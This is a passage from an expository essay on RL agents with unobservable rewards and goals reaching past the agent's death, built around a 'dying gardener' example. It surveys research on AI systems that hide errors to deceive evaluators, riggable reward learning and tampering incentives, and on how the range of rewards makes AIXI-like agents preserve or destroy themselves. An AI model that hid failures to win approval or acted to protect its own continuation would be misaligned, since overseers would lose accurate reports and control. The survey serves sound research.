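If even one reward is never observable, the agent may be unable to learn the best policy, and the problem is then "unsolvable". In the extreme case, the agent never observes any reward, and any policy might be the best one. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes this case as "hopeless".

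Kazemipour and colleagues recommend pessimism in unsolvable problems. Their agent first makes a serious effort to observe every reward. It then assumes that any reward it still hasn't seen is the lowest possible, and does the best it can on that assumption. In one of their illustrations, the agent chooses some gold bars over a snake and over something it will never see, which may be a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold.

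They tested this on a grid in which some cells carried a penalty of 10 that the agent could never observe. Their algorithm learned to avoid those cells and reach the treasure. An earlier algorithm kept visiting them because it had started with random guesses about their rewards and could never correct them. The new algorithm is also the first for such problems with a guarantee that applies after a finite number of steps. The number of steps on which it may do badly is inversely proportional to the chance of seeing the observable rewards, so a monitor that works 5 per cent of the time can mean about twenty times as many bad steps as one that always works.

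Pessimism, the worst-case rule, would be a poor policy for the dying gardener. Because the gardener never sees the fruit, it would have to assume that planting yields a reward of 0, and it would choose to rest for a reward of 1. The rule makes sense for an agent with no evidence about the hidden reward, but the gardener has seen how other saplings fared, and belief-computed reward uses that evidence. How well this works depends on how good the gardener's beliefs are, as the random guesses in the grid experiment show.

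### Rewards that some experiment could reveal

Kosoy's middle course is to allow rewards that the agent doesn't perceive but rule out those that no experiment could detect. An ordinary model gives its states arbitrary labels, and two states can have different rewards even if nothing the agent does could tell them apart. Kosoy instead uses *instrumental states*. An instrumental state specifies, for every policy the agent might follow, the probabilities of everything the agent would then observe. If two states agree on all these probabilities, they are the same state and have the same reward. The good and bad states in the unlearnable example are therefore the same state, and the problem can't arise.

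An *instrumental reward function* assigns a number to each instrumental state, subject to two conditions. The reward of a half-and-half mixture of two states must be the average of their rewards, because no experiment could distinguish the mixture from a coin flip between them. Differences between states that would show up only in the very distant future can have only a small effect on the reward.

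Kosoy proves that every reward of this kind has an unbiased test. There is some experiment, certain to end eventually, and some way of scoring its results, such that the average score equals the reward of the state that existed when the experiment began:

$$R(\mu) = E_{h\sim(\mu,\,\pi)}[\,\text{score}(h)\,]$$

Here μ is the instrumental state, π is the policy the agent follows during the experiment, and *h* is the resulting history. Conversely, any such experiment with a bounded score defines an instrumental reward function.

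Suppose a gardener's reward is the fraction of the 100 trees in a walled orchard that are in fruit. The gardener can look over the wall at one tree, picked at random, and score 1 if it is in fruit and 0 if it is not. If 30 trees are in fruit, the average score is 0.3. This test is unbiased only in the sense that its average score equals the reward, since any single look gives 0 or 1.

The agent doesn't have to run the test, and sometimes it shouldn't. Kosoy imagines a machine that wants there to be paperclips inside a sealed box. It shapes scrap metal in the box by pulling levers on the outside, and it can open a shutter to look in. But opening the shutter makes the tools inside thrash and ruin whatever they have made. The machine can look now and then to learn how the levers work, but it must keep the shutter closed most of the time to have paperclips. So it mostly pursues something it can't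 see, but its reward is still well defined because looking would have revealed it.

#### What the repair leaves out

The restriction excludes some sensible purposes as well as the spaghetti monster example. In *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, Baisero and Amato (2021) study models whose states, much like those in Kosoy's, consist of predictions about future observations. They prove that such a model can represent a reward accurately as a weighted sum of its predictions only if the list of reward values, one for each underlying state, is a weighted sum of the lists of test probabilities.

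One of Baisero and Amato's examples fails this condition. An agent walks up and down a corridor of five cells and earns rewards for picking up a load at one end and dropping it at the other. The problem has ten underlying states, since the agent can be in any of the five cells with or without a load. But the agent sees only whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or somewhere between, so carrying a load makes no difference to anything it will observe. Five predictions are enough to describe its future observations, and none of them indicates whether it should get a reward for unloading. Baisero and Amato also found that a non-trivial share of the standard problems in a public collection fail the condition.

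The corridor agent could remember whether it had picked anything up. Kosoy allows for this with *semi-instrumental* rewards, which depend on the agent's history as well as on the instrumental state. An agent that forgets its history may then never be able to estimate its reward again. These rewards are also so flexible that the triviality objection applies again. Kosoy suggests that the narrower class is a better model of goal-directed behaviour because its rewards depend only on the state of the environment.

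#### Learning without seeing the reward

An agent that doesn't perceive its reward can still learn to do well if it has a test available. Kosoy proves this for an agent that sees which state it is in but doesn't know what the state means. Her example is a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see every ball perfectly, but until it weighs some it doesn't know which metal is heavier.

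The algorithm picks one hypothesis about the world at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Then it runs the test, updates its beliefs and picks again. The theorem gives an upper bound on its regret per step, and this bound falls to zero as the agent becomes more patient. The bound is higher if the test takes longer or if the possible reward functions are more varied.

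This limit falls by a factor of 10 when the agent's horizon is 1,000 times longer, ignoring a slowly changing logarithmic factor. The corresponding limit for an agent that perceives its reward falls by a factor of about 32. So not seeing the reward slows learning but doesn't prevent it. The theorem assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake, so it doesn't cover the dying gardener.

### Whether the agent pursues its own optimism

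An agent whose reward is its own expectation might seem able to earn more by becoming more hopeful. Kaelbling and colleagues raise this worry, noting that their agent seems to earn reward for "merely believing" that it is in good states. They answer that the agent updates its beliefs using a correct model of the world, so its beliefs match the real probabilities and its reward matches the real expected reward.

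The averaging argument supports them and requires only that the agent judge its plans by its present beliefs. Looking at the roots might raise or lower the gardener's hopes, but the gardener can't expect it to raise them. Asking a neighbour who always predicts a good harvest won't help either, because a gardener that knows the neighbour does this will learn nothing from the answer. Information can raise the gardener's expected reward only by helping the gardener act better, as testing the seeds did, and then the expected fruit rises by the same amount.

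*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows what happens when an agent can influence what it learns. The paper's agents are uncertain about what to value, whereas the gardener is uncertain about what will happen, but the mathematics is similar. In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. The banker's reward function yields 10 and the doctor's yields 1. If the parents agree, and are equally likely to favour either career, the child can expect 5.5 whichever parent it asks. But if the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can get 10 by asking its mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process *riggable* and note that the child isn't really learning anything, since it picks its own answer.

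They also show that a correct average isn't always enough protection. Before a game of chess, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and normally the agent is rewarded for winning with that colour. It can choose beforehand to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Either way, the chance that the reward is for a white win is one half. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A stronger condition rules out such tricks. It requires that facts about the environment alone determine what the agent ought to learn. Whether a tree fruits is such a fact, and the gardener's beliefs about it don't affect the tree.

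Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents whose reward depends on their beliefs. An agent has no incentive to tamper with its predictive model if it evaluates the future with its current model and assumes that it will keep choosing by that model. The proof requires that the reward function stay fixed and that the agent's beliefs affect the world only through its actions. This result explains why the gardener that judged the delusion-inducing drug by its present beliefs refused it.

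A reward based on the agent's beliefs can still fail in two ways. First, the reward function may interpret those beliefs incorrectly. If retraining changed the model so that the number for the chance of fruit now stood for the chance of frost, the same reward function would reward killing the tree. Second, the agent may have no beliefs about the outcome. A model that learns only to predict the agent's observations need not track anything that no future observation could reveal. A gardener with such a model might predict the weather on its last afternoon very well and have no belief about next year's fruit.

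The objection is much stronger when someone other than the agent estimates the outcome. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses AI systems that learn from the ratings of people who see only part of what the systems do. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. A user who sees no errors can't tell whether the assistant did nothing or hid a failed installation. If the user takes the more optimistic view, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors.

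Now suppose the garden's owner lives abroad and pays the gardener according to photographs. When the owner sees a picture of a sapling, they put the chance of fruit at 0.8 and pay the gardener 4. Planting a real sapling takes all afternoon, but sticking a plastic one in the ground takes a minute and leaves time to rest.

| | Comfort plus the owner's estimate | Comfort plus the real expected fruit |
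|---|---|---|
| Plant a real sapling | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Put up a plastic one and rest | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

A gardener that maximises its pay puts up the plastic sapling. A gardener that calculates its reward from its own beliefs would know that the sapling was plastic and would plant a real one. By Turner's test, the first gardener is a reward-seeker, because it takes the reward without the tree. The second is outcome-directed, even though its reward is also an expectation of fruit.

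Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases in which what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees. If the policy that looks best to the evaluator isn't truly the best, it must make its results look better than they are, sacrifice real value to make a good impression, or both. Apparent and real performance match if the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows exactly what policy the agent is following. An owner who met these conditions could pay the gardener correctly without looking at any photographs, but Lang and colleagues consider them unrealistic.

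## What happens to the sum of rewards when the agent dies

An agent that rewards itself for the fruit it expects its trees to bear has to do so before it dies, because the usual definitions of the sum of rewards give everything after the agent's last step a value of zero. The zero can come from the way a task ends, from the discount factor or from gaps in the agent's predictions. This zero affects both whether the agent plants trees and how it treats its own survival.

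### Where the zero comes from

Many reinforcement learning tasks are divided into separate runs, called episodes. An episode ends when the system enters a *terminal* or *absorbing* state, which Murphy defines as a state that leads only back to itself, with a reward of 0 each time. A new episode may then start. This suits a game of Go, where nothing after the last move affects the result. But if the gardener's death is the absorbing state, the tree grows and fruits while every step has a reward of 0.

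*Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) gets the same effect without an absorbing state by setting the discount factor to 0 on the one transition that ends a run. In its example, an agent walks along a chain of three states, and stepping off the right-hand end takes it back to the start. The agent still receives rewards after that step, but they add nothing to the value of the earlier states. Similarly, the tree may fruit after the gardener dies, but the gardener's sum multiplies the fruit's reward of 5 by 0.

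If the discount factor γ is read as the agent's chance of surviving each step, the weight on future rewards falls gradually towards zero as death becomes more likely. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, a 2021 paper, warns that this reading may be inaccurate when the chance of dying depends on the agent's state or actions. For example, a gardener who climbs a rotten tree is in more danger than one who sits under it, but a constant γ gives both the same life expectancy.

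An agent may also be unsure how dangerous its life is. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) assumes a constant but unknown death rate, with the agent's uncertainty following a gamma distribution, a standard curve for positive quantities. The chance of surviving for *t* years is then

$$S(t) = \left(\frac{\beta}{\beta+t}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where α and β describe the agent's beliefs and α/β is the average rate it expects. With α at 1 and β at 10, the expected rate is 0.1 a year and the chance of surviving 40 years is 10/50, or 0.2. An agent certain that the rate was 0.1 would put that chance at about 0.018. Uncertainty therefore gives a reward 40 years away about eleven times the weight. This makes the agent more patient about rewards it may live to collect, but fruit that comes after its death still counts for nothing.

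*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) distinguishes death from the end of an ordinary run, after which somebody resets the agent. A mortal agent is never reset, and in its own model of the world, none of its actions lead out of the dead state. Death is an ending relative to the agent, since other people may still repair some of its parts. The sapling the gardener planted, for example, keeps growing after the gardener is dead and can no longer act.

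### Zero is not a neutral value

Whether a value of 0 makes death attractive depends on the rewards for staying alive. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, includes a world with three states in which the agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the run early. The agent should keep going in the version where every reward is +1 and stop at once in the version where every reward is −1. Many programs that learn by imitation wrongly assign 0 to the terminal state whatever the task. If such a program has learned negative rewards for everything else, it ends the run early in both versions, and gets the −1 version right only by luck.

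Positive rewards make an agent prolong a task it should finish, which *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls *survival bias*. Negative rewards make the agent end a task too early, which the paper calls *termination bias*. One remedy is to learn a reward for the absorbing state too. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) recommends treating the terminal state's value as adjustable and lowering it when rewards are positive, so that the agent avoids that state.

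Agents that don't maximise an ordinary reward raise the same issue. In the theory of active inference, an agent tries to minimise a quantity that rises with unwelcome outcomes and with uncertainty. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, simulate such an agent on a five-by-five grid with two unreliable food sources. The agent uses energy at every step and dies when it runs out, so they had to choose a penalty for being dead.

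When the penalty for dying was 0, agents that chose fairly randomly rated being nearly dead above being full of energy, so they were in effect rewarded for starving. With a penalty of about 1,382, the agent lived far longer but became rigidly cautious and kept to a small part of the grid. That figure is the agent's dislike of having no energy, summed over every later step with a discount factor of 0.99. With a penalty of 100, the agent both survived and explored. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 100 in their main experiments, although it is inconsistent with the dislike they had given the agent. Agents that chose with almost no randomness behaved much the same at all three penalties. Each penalty is a constant, so it can make an agent more or less careful with its life but can't give it a reason to prefer one outcome after its death to another.

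### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the most detailed treatment of death in this literature. It is about AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program that could be producing its observations. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no general method can identify them all in advance. AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can therefore add up to less than 1.

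Suppose the gardener opens its shed in a storm and gives a probability of 0.6 to finding dry tools and 0.3 to finding wet ones. If these are the only observations it could make, a probability of 0.1 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the chance that the agent dies and so observes nothing:

$$L(h,a) = 1 - \sum_e P(e \mid h,a)$$

Here *h* is the agent's history, *a* is its next action and *e* is a possible next observation together with its reward. An agent chooses each action in response to its latest observation, so if no observation comes, it can't act again.

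They also define death in the more familiar way, as entering a state where the agent receives the same observation and reward forever. They prove that the two definitions give every policy the same value if the reward in the dead state is 0. A policy's value is the sum of rewards multiplied by their probabilities, so a missing observation and an observation with a reward of 0 both add nothing to it. An agent can therefore take account of death without representing it explicitly.

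#### Moving the scale

Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative and some available action has a value above 0, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If every reward is negative, the agent takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately whenever one is available.

Suppose the gardener can stay off a rotten bridge and live for one more time step, for a reward of 0.5, or walk on to the bridge and die, for a total of 0. It stays off the bridge. If we subtract 1 from every reward the gardener can get while alive, living gives −0.5 and dying still gives 0, so the gardener walks on to the bridge. The tree doesn't affect either choice because the sum doesn't include it, so the gardener would walk on to the bridge even if it could have used the extra time step to plant the sapling.

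This is strange because the zero point of a utility scale is normally arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every outcome's utility doesn't change the preferences the scale represents. But subtracting 1 from the reward at each step takes more from a long life than from a short one. Without discounting, a life of ten steps worth 1 each totals 10, and a life of two steps worth 3 each totals 6. After the subtraction, the totals are 0 and 4, so the short life is preferred even though no reward is negative.

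Martin and colleagues conclude that the range of rewards determines how strongly an agent tries to preserve itself. They tentatively suggest that designers could use this as a safeguard, by building an AI system with negative rewards that would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so. They acknowledge that such a system would itself be dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself.

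### An agent that should sometimes die

With the numbers used so far, an agent prefers either living or dying in general, but some purposes call for death only in particular circumstances. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy imagines a robot bodyguard whose main goal is to keep one person alive. If assassins open fire, the robot's best plan may be to block the bullets with its body, provided that this gives the person a chance to escape or someone else a chance to stop the attack.

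Suppose the person's survival is worth 10 and the robot's continued service is worth 3. If the robot doesn't block the bullets, the person dies. If it blocks them, it is destroyed, and the person escapes with probability 0.9 if the back door is unlocked and 0.1 if it is locked. Blocking is therefore worth 9 when the door is unlocked and 1 when it is locked. Not blocking is worth 3, so the robot should block only when the door is unlocked.

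Kosoy's theory assumes that observations go on for ever, and the simplest way to include death is to add a special observation that the agent never receives before death and always receives afterwards. But states in that theory differ only if some observation could tell them apart, so being dead is a single state with a single reward. For the robot to act correctly, that reward would have to be above 3 when the door is unlocked and below 3 when it is locked. No constant can be both. (A belief-computed reward at the robot's last living step would get round this, with the drawbacks already described.)

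Another possibility is that the dead agent becomes a "ghost", which still observes the world but can't affect it. The robot's ghost would see whether the person got away, so different aftermaths could have different rewards. Kosoy notes that an agent that favours simple hypotheses might come to expect this without anyone designing it to. If an AI system watches a room through a camera, a simple prediction is that the video will continue even after somebody switches the system off. Kosoy considers this a very fragile basis for sensible behaviour. The agent may not make such a prediction, and no later observation can correct a bad one.

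People may do something similar. In the essay *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth writes that when he plans for consequences he won't live to experience, he pictures either blackness or watching events without being able to influence them. Only the second picture helps him plan, because blackness looks the same whether or not the plan works.

Kosoy's remaining repair allows many dead states that all produce the same observation but have different rewards. This gives the robot exactly the preferences it should have. But no experiment can distinguish the states, so the theory's guarantees about learning no longer apply. The agent can still choose the best action according to its initial beliefs and the evidence it has seen. Kosoy finds this standard too weak, because it doesn't guarantee how well the agent will do in any particular environment,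 and too strong, because meeting it would take an impractical amount of computation.

Kosoy hopes that some of those guarantees could be restored by letting the agent delegate decisions to an adviser who already knows which actions are irreversible and when they are worth taking. Rewards in dead states could then take any values, while rewards in living states would still have to be testable. Kosoy thinks a guarantee about learning is plausible under these conditions but leaves the proof to future work. Kosoy also speculates that people who die for others rely on their society as an adviser. That could explain sacrifice by individuals but not by humanity as a whole, which has nobody to advise it.

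### Learning to sacrifice oneself

In *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) trained teams of agents on a task that requires one of them to die. Five agents are shut in a dungeon with three dragons, one of which carries the key to the exit. An agent that runs into this dragon kills it and makes it drop the key, but also disappears from the game. A teammate must then carry the key to the door while avoiding the other two dragons. The whole group gets a reward of 1 if anyone escapes.

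The agent that makes the escape possible is gone when the reward arrives. Cohen and colleagues call this problem *posthumous credit assignment*. They first tried a standard algorithm called PPO, which trains each agent on what happens while it is still in the game. Teams trained this way escaped about half the time, when an agent ran into the right dragon by accident. Their results got worse as training continued, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the dragon.

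Cohen and colleagues' method uses a shared evaluator to estimate the whole group's future reward from the observations of the agents still in the game. It credits each agent with the difference between the group's reward and the reward expected before that agent's action is taken into account. An agent that died to get the key therefore gets credit for the escape that followed, and teams trained this way learned to make the sacrifice.

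An older method also learned self-sacrifice, though more slowly, by keeping dead agents in an absorbing state until the game ended. Unlike the gardener, agents in this absorbing state still received the group's later rewards. So an absorbing state is compatible with self-sacrifice as long as its reward can depend on what the surviving agents do.

The dead agent still receives nothing. The training program receives the group's reward and uses it to adjust the policy that agents follow in later games. This works because the game is repeated and the evaluator outlives each agent. The gardener dies only once, and nobody can use the fruit to correct the gardener's policy afterwards.

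### Utilities for lives that end

Wyeth and Hutter give AIXI a utility function that covers finite histories as well as infinite ones. On the death interpretation, a finite history is a life that ended at that point. Its utility need not equal the sum of the rewards collected so far, so a designer can assign a value to dying after a particular life.

They illustrate the standard value function with a "perilous" environment. At each step the agent chooses action 1, which is safe and has a reward of 1, or action 2, which has a reward of 2 but a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always chooses 2 collects the reward at step *t* only if it has survived *t* coin flips, so its policy is worth

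$$2\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18+\dots\right)=\tfrac23$$

The safe policy wins, but only because of how this calculation treats the missing probability. Other treatments give different results:

| What happens to the missing probability | Always choose 1 | Always choose 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent dies, and nothing afterwards counts | 1 | 2/3 |
| The agent dies, and only endless lives count at all | 1 | 0 |
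| The agent dies and leaves a bequest worth 3 | 1 | 5/3 |
| The agent doesn't know what comes next and assumes the worst | 1 | 4/3 |
| The agent ignores the missing probability | 1 | 2 |

An alternative definition in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) counts rewards only if the agent never dies. If an agent dies after two steps, the rewards from those two steps are excluded from the sum. An agent that always chooses 2 is certain to die eventually, so its policy has a value of zero.

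The bequest is an invented example of a utility on finite histories. Its value of 3 is multiplied by the weight of the step at which the agent dies. This adds 3 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 1 to the value of the risky policy, making it better than the safe one.

#### Ignorance instead of death

Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance. A program that stops producing output has stopped making predictions, which doesn't have to mean that the agent has died. The agent could consider every way of filling the gap and assume the worst. When the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case is a reward of 0 for ever, which has the same value as death. In the perilous environment the lowest reward is 1, so the agent is sure of at least 1 at every step, which is worth 1 in total. The extra 1 at each step it survives adds 1/3, which brings the value to 4/3,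 so an agent that reasons this way takes the risk.

In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note on the paper, Wyeth says that nobody has sufficiently justified the death interpretation. Wyeth gives two reasons for doubt. A program may stop at a point that has nothing to do with danger to the agent. AIXI might also predict that its machinery will be destroyed but its observations will continue, as an endless series of black images from a broken camera. Wyeth also sees no obvious reason to assume the worst. One alternative is to ignore programs that make no prediction and scale up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the perilous environment, this amounts to assuming that the agent can't die.

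A surviving AIXI moves towards that assumption by itself. Martin and colleagues prove that each time it survives a real risk of death, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe. Suppose an agent initially considers the perilous environment and an otherwise identical safe one equally likely. If it chooses action 2 ten times and survives, its odds in favour of safety rise to 1,024 to 1. Only its death would be evidence that the environment is perilous, and it can't learn from that.

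An agent learns nothing about a risk it never takes. If one action is safe and another means jumping off a cliff, AIXI keeps choosing the safe one and continues to believe that jumping might kill it. But an agent that has survived many risks will see little point in preparing for its own death, so if such an agent were a gardener, it might put off planting every year.

### When waiting always pays

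The continuity condition that Wyeth and Hutter use to guarantee an optimal policy also covers agents that can die. It requires that, as death cuts short an otherwise endless life at later and later times, the utility of the shortened life approaches that of the endless one.

Their example of a goal that breaks the condition works like Mennen's, in which an immortal gardener always does better to pick the fruit a year later. Acting at step *t* earns 1 − 1/*t*, and never acting earns nothing. No policy is optimal, because acting a step later always earns more, but an agent that would accept a result within 1 per cent of the limit of 1 can act at step 100.

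A risk of death solves this problem if the agent cares only about rewards it lives to receive. With a 5 per cent chance of dying each year, the best year to act is the fifth, because after that the risk of waiting another year outweighs the gain. The problem returns if the agent doesn't mind who acts. If the gardener wants the best possible harvest, whoever picks it, and can leave instructions to an endless line of successors, then whatever year it chooses, a later one would be better.

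A badly chosen value for death can create the same problem. Suppose an agent gets 1 at every step, with the same halving weights as before, and can choose when to die. Its death adds a bequest worth 3, whenever it happens. Dying after *n* steps is worth 1 − 1/2^*n* + 3, which rises towards 4 as *n* grows, but never dying is worth only 1. The agent always does better by delaying its death another step, but if it delays for ever it loses the bequest. The bequest in the table avoids this because its weight shrinks along with those of the other rewards.

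The goal "eventually, a tree fruits here" isn't continuous either. However many years pass without fruit, the tree might still fruit the next year, so the value of a fruitless history can always jump from 0 to 5. The goal "a tree fruits here within fifty years" is continuous, because nothing after the fiftieth year affects it. Continuity is sufficient for a best plan to exist but not necessary, since a gardener that can only plant or rest has a best choice under either goal.

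### What the value must depend on

An after-death goal can guide a choice only if the value placed on the time after death can differ between two worlds in which the agent's history is the same. A constant can't differ in this way, whether it is 0 or a heavy penalty. A utility on finite histories can't either, because it gives one number to the life in which the gardener planted and died, and somebody would have to change that number for different soil.

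Kosoy's unobservable dead states do meet the requirement. Suppose there are two of them for the gardener, one worth 5 in which the tree has fruited and one worth 0 in which it hasn't. Planting is then worth 4 and resting 1.5, as in the original choice, and the dead states' values of 5 and 0 can stay the same in any soil.

The values for life and death must also share one scale. If 1 is subtracted from the total value of every outcome, including its aftermath, the totals become 3 for planting and 0.5 for resting in rich soil, so the margin is still 2.5. The fruit should count once, or have its own discount or deadline, because a reward of 5 at every step forever would have no finite total.

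## Whether an inner reward can carry a purpose beyond the agent's life

We can explain why the gardener plants by assigning value to events after its death. We can also leave those events out and suppose that the gardener enjoys planting. Its reward then comes the same afternoon, and the tree can still fruit later. The example stipulates that the gardener gets no such enjoyment, but people and animals do find many activities rewarding in themselves, and some of these rewards may exist because of effects that the individual never lives to see.

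### What makes a reward intrinsic

Psychologists call people intrinsically motivated when they do something because it is interesting or enjoyable, and not for a separate result. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, trace the term to a 1950 paper by Harry Harlow about rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any other reward. They also mention hungry rats that explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating.

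According to an influential theory by the psychologist Clark Hull, an activity that meets no bodily need can become rewarding only through association with something that does. Exploration doesn't fit this theory. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such an association. Learned rewards also fade unless food or something similar keeps following them, but exploration stays rewarding without this.

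In reinforcement learning, an *intrinsic reward* is one that the agent generates for itself, whatever its task. An animal's brain also generates the reward signal for food, so the signal's location doesn't make a reward intrinsic. Singh and colleagues think intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. Eating and play both help an animal reproduce, but play does so less directly.

Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, and Dhakan, Merrick and colleagues (2018), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types*, describe the main kinds that researchers have given to artificial agents. A gardener might have any of them:

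- *Novelty* rewards the gardener for meeting something new, such as an unfamiliar beetle.
- *Surprise* rewards it for a wrong prediction, as when a seed sprouts early.
- *Learning progress* rewards it for getting better at predicting, say, which seeds will sprout.
- *Competence* rewards it for working at the right level of difficulty, such as on a graft it can almost manage.
- *Self-set goals* reward it for reaching a target of its own, such as clearing a bed by noon.

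A simple formula rewards the agent for doing things it hasn't done recently. If *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took a particular action in a particular place, the reward for taking it again is

$$1-\frac{1}{c}$$

A gardener that repeats what it did one step ago gets a reward of 1 − 1/1 = 0. It gets 0.5 for something it last did two steps ago and 0.9 for something it last did ten steps ago. The reward never runs out, because an action becomes more rewarding the longer the gardener goes without doing it.

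### Giving the agent a different measure from the designer's

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, ask which reward a designer should give an agent. The designer has a measure of success, which they call *fitness*, and the agent has a reward function *r*. The agent, *A*, spends its life in some environment *E*, learning from *r* and producing a history *h*. The designer then scores the history as *F(h)*. The *optimal reward function* is the one that leads to the highest average score across all the environments the agent might face:

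$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r}\;E_{E}\,E_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

The agent tries to maximise *r* and needn't know anything about *F*. One candidate for *r* is a *fitness-based* reward, which depends only on whether the score has just gone up. The best candidate therefore can't do worse than the fitness-based reward, and Singh and colleagues ran simulations to find out whether it does better.

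#### Hunger and thirst

In one experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 whenever it eats. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After the agent drinks, thirst has a 10 per cent chance of returning at each step. The corners that hold food and water vary between environments, so each agent has to learn where to go.

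Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions. Many produced more eating than the best fitness-based reward, and all of these made being thirsty worse than not being thirsty. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. The size of this gap mattered a good deal, because some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

#### Boxes

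The other experiment replaces the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contains food, which escapes unless the agent eats it on the step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life and contain food for the next 10,000, so no reward function can raise fitness during the first half.

The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so a hungry agent lost the least reward by opening boxes. It spent the first half of its life running between empty boxes and opening them, and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn at that point that opening boxes led to food.

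These agents prepared for food 10,000 steps away, although their discount factor of 0.99 gave a reward at that distance a weight of only about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. They prepared because the designers' search had found a reward for an immediate act that happened to be useful later, not because they valued the distant food.

#### Why the better reward is better

Singh and colleagues also tested the formula for neglected actions, using a simulated bird that hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever the bird eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, and the bird can see it only by going there. The bird plans with a faulty model that leads it to expect worms where it found them before.

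| Bird's reward | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so it moves at random | 60.5 |
| For eating and for neglected actions | 408.7 |

The best combination was 0.147 for eating plus 0.989 times the reward for neglected actions. An action the bird hadn't taken for ten steps therefore earned about 0.89, six times the reward for eating, even though only eating worms counted as success.

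An agent with fewer limitations needs less help of this kind. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) gave the bird a clear view of the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. Rewarding neglected actions helped most when the bird planned a moderate distance ahead. When it planned eight steps ahead, which was always enough to reach a worm, rewarding only eating worked just as well. They conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's.

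The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels make a similar point about people, in a passage quoted by Singh and colleagues. An agent that fully understood the world would do best, in evolutionary terms, by trying to maximise its expected number of descendants. Agents that understand less benefit from valuing intermediate things such as food and sex.

### Descendants the parent never meets

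Suppose an insect lays 100 eggs in autumn and dies before they hatch in spring. It will leave about 80 young if it lays them under damp bark, where each egg has a 0.8 chance of hatching, and about 10 if it lays them in the open, where the chance is 0.1. A reward for each hatching would come after the insect's death, so it couldn't affect where the insect lays. A reward for laying eggs on something damp comes while the insect is alive and can affect that choice. Insects that inherit this reward leave eight times as many young as insects that lay in the open, so the reward spreads, even though no insect needs to know what an egg becomes.

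This example goes slightly beyond the framework of Singh and colleagues, in which fitness is a function of the agent's lifetime history, because the insect's history is the same however many eggs hatch. But the agent never uses the fitness function, so fitness can also depend on events after the agent's death, whether a designer or natural selection shapes the reward. Only the reward has to be determined by what happens during the agent's life.

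The insect also shows that the conjecture about agents without limits does not hold in every case. The bird could eventually reach any worm by planning further ahead, but no amount of planning would let the insect receive a reward for hatching. To do without the reward for dampness, the insect would have to value the hatching itself, or reward itself in autumn for the hatching it expects.

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this arrangement as two loops. Selection slowly changes the reward functions that agents inherit, and each agent learns quickly from its own reward during its life. Good rewards can go out of date because agents that evolve together affect one another's fitness. Engineers now automate the slow loop. In *R^2E* (2026), a language model combines parts of the two best-performing reward functions found so far into a new one.

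A designer could try to reward an agent directly for its descendants. One reward proposed in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) gives an agent 1 for every related set of genes currently alive, multiplied by how similar those genes are to its own. This would encourage the agent to protect relatives during its life. But if it receives the reward only while it is alive, young that hatch after its death add nothing to that reward, and it has no more reason than before to choose the bark.

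#### Whether anyone has the purpose

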